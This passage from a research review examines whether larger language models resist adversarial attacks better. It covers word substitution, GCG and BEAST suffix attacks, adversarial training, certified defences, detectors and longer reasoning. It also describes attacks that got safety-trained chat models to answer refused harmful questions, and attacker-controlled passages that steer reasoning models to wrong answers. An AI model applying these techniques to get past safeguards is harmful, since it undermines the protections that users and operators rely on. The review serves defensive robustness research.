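|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.57 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 4.54 | 5.07 | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 4.38 | 5.03 | 0.65 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 4.29 | 4.89 | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 4.22 | 4.81 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
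| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.56 | 1.19 |

With 5% of tokens changed, choosing the replacements by search added about the same amount to the loss at every model size. With 30% changed, the added loss varied more but showed no steady trend with size within GPT-2. The search helped the attack about as much against the largest model as against the smallest.

The larger models had lower losses under both kinds of change, but they also predict ordinary text better. Chan and colleagues give the loss on unaltered text only for the smallest GPT-2 (3.92), so the table does not show whether random changes harmed the larger models less.

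Chan and colleagues had six models continue original and altered passages, and measured how much the two continuations differed on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5% of tokens replaced at random, the difference was 0.18 for all six models. With chosen replacements, it was 0.24 to 0.26. If classifiers behave the same way, the number of attempts an attack makes cannot fully explain the small gain, because larger models would be no steadier under random changes either.

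A different continuation is not necessarily a mistake. Random tokens are also much more disruptive than synonyms. In the smallest GPT-2, replacing 5% of words with WordNet synonyms raised the loss by 0.30, compared with 0.89 for random tokens. The loss also appears to include the model's predictions of the replaced tokens, and those tokens would surprise even a perfect reader.

Chan and colleagues also traced how a change spreads inside the smallest GPT-2. They ran the model on an altered passage, restored the original output of one attention head (a component that passes information between positions in the text), and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired the most, which suggests that a substituted word may do harm partly because the network copies it forward. The link held after they accounted for a head's layer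 and strength, with a rank correlation of 0.73 for the loss under random token changes. This is only a correlation, and they did not repeat the analysis on the larger models.

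## What size adds when models are trained to resist attacks

Ordinary training rewards a model for correct answers on ordinary text, so extra parameters don't necessarily make it harder to attack. Adversarial training also rewards correct answers on attacked text, so size might matter more there. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested models trained each way in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

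The researchers mainly tested Pythia, a family of decoder-only models. With classification heads added, the ten models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the widest range of any series described here. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This family is more capable, but its training is less openly documented.

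They fine-tuned the models on up to six tasks. Four were spotting spam, judging IMDB reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and picking the more harmless of two. The other two, used only with Pythia, were checking whether two passwords match and comparing the lengths of two words.

### Adding tokens instead of replacing words

Howe and colleagues' attacks leave the text as it is and add a string of tokens at the end. The main one, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses gradients to list promising replacements for them, tries a batch, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, without gradients. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" at the end of an office email.

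This avoids the main weakness of the synonym tests, where a substitution can change the meaning of the text. Adding meaningless words after a film review does not change the reviewer's opinion, and the researchers checked samples by hand to confirm that the labels were still correct. Larger models' sensitivity to changes in meaning therefore cannot hide a gain from size.

A model can resist an added string by ignoring it, but it cannot ignore replaced words without losing part of the message. The study is good evidence on whether size alone makes it hard to search for attacks that work on a model, but weaker evidence on how much size or training would help against synonym substitution.

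### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task.

The spam result is hard to dismiss. Each point is the median of at least three training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues used one run per model when they tested T5 and OPT. Models of every size classified at least 98% of texts correctly before the attack, and the attack's success rate counts only those texts.

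Within Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on IMDB and harmlessness, but not clearly on helpfulness and not on spam. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen2.5's very large pretraining dataset also contributed.

Success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computing power. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent, the researchers fitted

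log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b.

When attacks rarely succeed, ρ grows roughly as κ^a, so extra compute helps the attacker less when a is smaller. Larger models often had a smaller a, with exceptions such as BEAST on spam. Larger Pythia models also took more search steps to defeat, but the number of steps was about the same across Qwen2.5 sizes.

In one test, attacks did succeed less often with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues used them to try to make chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions they had refused. Unlike the classifiers, these models had undergone safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learned more from it.

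### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises

E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ],

where x is a text with label y, L is the loss, T is the set of changes allowed and E is the average over the training data. The maximum stands for an attack that finds the most harmful version of each text. Training then adjusts the model to answer that version correctly. Real attacks only approximate the maximum, and for text even an approximation requires a slow search.

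In each round, Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack 200 training texts and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. They strengthened the attack from round to round because a weak one soon stopped finding errors.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

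Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more compute. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute needed to process a text rises roughly in proportion. Even if the largest model needed only a tenth as many training rounds as the smallest, it would use about 150 times as much compute. Models of different sizes also improved at similar rates, so those that began with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

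On the spam task, adversarial training was a far better use of compute than pretraining a larger model. An attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute. A Pythia model 50 times larger takes about 50 times as much compute to pretrain, and the larger model was easier to attack on this task.

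The protection carried over well from GCG to BEAST at every size. Howe and colleagues then moved the harmful string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably safe when the string came at the start.

Larger models were thus better at applying the training to a slightly different attack. But a word-substitution attack can change words anywhere in a text, so the failure against attacks at the start of the text suggests that training on added endings would give limited protection.

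### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, D, against the compute an attacker needs per text for a 2% success rate, A. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

A = C × D^s,

where C is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the attacker's cost. With a slope of 0.5, it raises the attacker's cost by only 41%, and an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender would be spending 1,024 times as much and the attacker would need only 32 times as much.

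Every model had a slope below 1, so attackers gained more when both sides increased their compute at the same rate. The slopes were even less favourable to defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The lines for larger models were higher, however, so the attacker needed more compute when the defender used the same amount. If this continued, attacking one text would eventually take more compute than the adversarial training. The defender would then be in a strong position, since the training happens once and protects every text. This is an extrapolation from the sizes tested, and for now the attacker has the advantage.

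Part of the rise comes from the extra computing needed to run a larger model. An attacker who runs a copy of the model has to do that computing. If the attacker instead sends queries to a company's servers, the company does the computing, and its prices and query limits may matter more.

### Training on shifted word vectors

Searching for attacked texts to train on is slow, so many defences, including FreeLB, PGD (projected gradient descent) and TAVAT, train on small harmful shifts in the word vectors instead.

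Wang and Lin tested all three in their 2025 benchmark, along with TTSO++, which changes how the model converts its raw scores into probabilities during training. The table shows their results for accuracy under a TextFooler attack, averaged over four datasets: two of film reviews, one of paraphrases and one of inference. BGE-M3 is a more recent model designed to represent texts as vectors.

| Model | Parameters | No defence | FreeLB | PGD | TAVAT | TTSO++ |
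|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 14.3% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 44.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 15.9% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 17.9% | 49.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 17.1% | 18.6% | 15.3% | 19.6% | 53.1% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 15.4% | 16.8% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 47.5% |

Without a defence, the four models were within three points of each other, and the largest was one point better than the smallest. Training on shifted vectors added two points on average and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the SemAttack study, the FreeLB model appeared about 18 points safer than DeBERTa-Large on texts made to fool BERT, but little of that advantage remains under direct attack.

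The gain may be small because the training does not match the attack. A synonym's vector can lie well outside the small region that the training covers, and most points inside that region correspond to no word. Training with FreeLB also took two to three times as long as ordinary training, and training with PGD took four to ten times as long.

TTSO++ added 30 points or more and took only about 10% longer. It divides the model's raw scores by a temperature T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

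T = 10 + 0.5 × H,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, H cannot exceed 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and 10.35. A fixed temperature of 10 did almost as well.

The large gain may not mean the model's answers are much more stable. TextFooler uses small changes in the model's confidence to choose which words to replace, so a defence that alters the confidence scores could lead it to choose the wrong words. Wang and Lin recognise that poorly calibrated confidence can make a model look robust, and present temperature scaling as a remedy. But both attacks in their benchmark rely on confidence scores, and an attack that uses only the predicted label would be a better test.

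### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several kinds of attack. For each altered text x′, they added a penalty proportional to

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the model's score and x is the original text. The penalty applies only when the alteration raises the score. They used it for crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, and they also trained on shifted word vectors.

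The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of search steps in brackets. The three attacks were also used on the Skywork reward models.

| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | ModernBERT swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
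| Shifted word vectors | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

The combined training worked best against crude edits and gradient-guided swaps. It hardly lowered the success rate of ModernBERT swaps, although the attack needed about 70% more steps. Against undefended Skywork reward models, the attack needed only 6% more steps at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Training therefore slowed this attack much more than size did, but neither stopped it.

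None of the training used ModernBERT's swaps, and training on them might have worked better. Heavier training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success rate to 89.7%. Tamber and colleagues also suggest that some ModernBERT swaps make sense in context. If so, a higher score is not necessarily an error.

Training against word changes did not reliably protect models against inserted text, or vice versa. Rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, tended to become easier to fool with crude edits when they were trained more strongly against inserted text.

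The combined training lowered the reward model's average accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues also trained chatbots using versions of the reward model with and without this training, and another language model slightly preferred the answers of chatbots trained with the more robust version. They did not attack adversarially trained reward models of different sizes, so the study does not show whether larger ones benefit more.

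### Guarantees against substitutions

Adversarial training can leave errors that nobody has found. Certified robustness instead aims to prove that no substitution from a stated set can change the model's answer. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) pursues this by limiting how quickly a network's output can change.

Their method uses two sets of numbers. M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i changes with input number j. T_ijk is an upper limit on how much that steepness itself changes as input number k changes. If substitutions shift the word vectors by δ, output i changes by at most

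Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

Suppose there is one input number, M is 2, T is 4 and the largest permitted shift is 0.1. The output can change by at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. If this limit holds for the scores of two labels and the correct label leads by more than 0.44, no permitted substitution can reverse their order. Bouri and colleagues add the sums of M and T to the loss during training, which lowers both limits.

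The second term does not strengthen this guarantee. M already limits the slope at every permitted input, so if every point between the original and altered inputs is permitted, the first term alone limits the change. In the example, the actual limit is 0.2. Reducing T may still help by making the network smoother, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

Bouri and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network. Based on the published settings, the LSTM has roughly 190,000 parameters, not counting its word vectors, so BERT-base is several hundred times larger. Their formulas are specific to these two designs, and they derive none for Transformers.

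The next table compares the method with ordinary training. Accuracy under attack is measured with PWWS, using only texts that the model got right before the attack.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 89.7% → 79.4% | 0.6% → 80.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.1% → 88.4% | 0.2% → 86.1% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 72.6% → 63.3% | 6.8% → 88.6% |
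| LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 74.7% → 66.4% | 12.2% → 88.0% |

The improvement under attack is very large, but in three of the four cases the model lost 8 to 10 points of ordinary accuracy. The study calls such figures "certified robust accuracy", but they measure how often the model withstood actual attacks, not how many texts have a proven guarantee.

The method's lead over earlier defences is also uncertain. Every other defence is less accurate under attack than on ordinary text, while S-GBT is usually more accurate. This would make sense if the earlier figures covered all texts and the S-GBT figures covered only those the model classified correctly before the attack, though the study reports using the same rule throughout. In that case, S-GBT's best figure for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, 90.7%, would amount to about 57% of all texts, compared with 67.3% for the strongest rival.

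Randomised smoothing is better suited to large models. The model labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the distribution of its answers is used to calculate how much the text can change without changing the result. The calculation does not depend on the network's design, which is why *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favours it for large models. The drawback is that the model has to run many times. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier smoothing methods as inefficient for this reason and proposes a more efficient version for synonym substitution in large language models.

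### Detecting replaced words

A separate detector can flag attacks without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, which learns during pretraining to spot replaced words. The method hides the five words ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. A large change suggests an attack, because hiding the substituted words often restores the original answer.

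On news items that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, the ELECTRA-based detector caught 97.5% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary texts. Its performance improved as ELECTRA grew from 14 to 335 million parameters. Size helped the detector more clearly than it helps most undefended classifiers, probably because the detector's task closely matches ELECTRA's pretraining. As a classifier on Adversarial GLUE, ELECTRA-Large got no such advantage from its pretraining.

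The attacks looked only for substitutions that fool BERT. As with Gupta and colleagues' detector, an attacker who knew about the program could look for substitutions that fool both models.

### The comparison with image models

Scale has helped more in image classification, particularly with adversarial training. AdvXL (2024) enlarged both the model and the training data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvXL's best model had about a billion parameters and trained on about 5 billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly, and 71% after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Earlier work scored more than ten points lower under attack.

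Adversarial training suits images better than text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so researchers can use gradients to find adversarial images directly, and a change of 4/255 almost never alters what a person sees. The model can therefore train on nearly the same changes that an attacker will use. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and even a close synonym may alter the meaning.

Howe and colleagues cite two studies that measured how image models' robustness grows with the compute used for adversarial training: *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). Both concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. AdvXL's best model still lost about 13 points under an attack that people would barely notice.

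### More computation at answer time

A model can also use more compute when it answers by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic and other mathematical problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote up to 25 attempts, learning from its failures. In many cases, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

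In some settings, however, the first small increases in reasoning made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. More reasoning also failed to stop attacks on rules with unclear limits, such as a ban on harmful advice, because the attacker could often find wording that did not clearly break the rule.

Those results are only indirect evidence about synonym substitution, because the arithmetic tests had one correct answer and a clear instruction about what to ignore. A film review with several altered words has no marked passage to ignore, and the changes may have made its correct label unclear. The direct evidence is no more encouraging, since adding reasoning to the small decision model StartLux did not reduce the share of its decisions that word changes flipped.

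In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also become more robust by reasoning for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The defence therefore depends partly on keeping those steps hidden, but the researchers warn that attackers may be able to extract them.

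*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example after adversarial training. It proposes that reasoning works better when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. It also reports that model size does not explain the results. If these findings hold for word substitution, longer reasoning would add to adversarial training but could not replace it.
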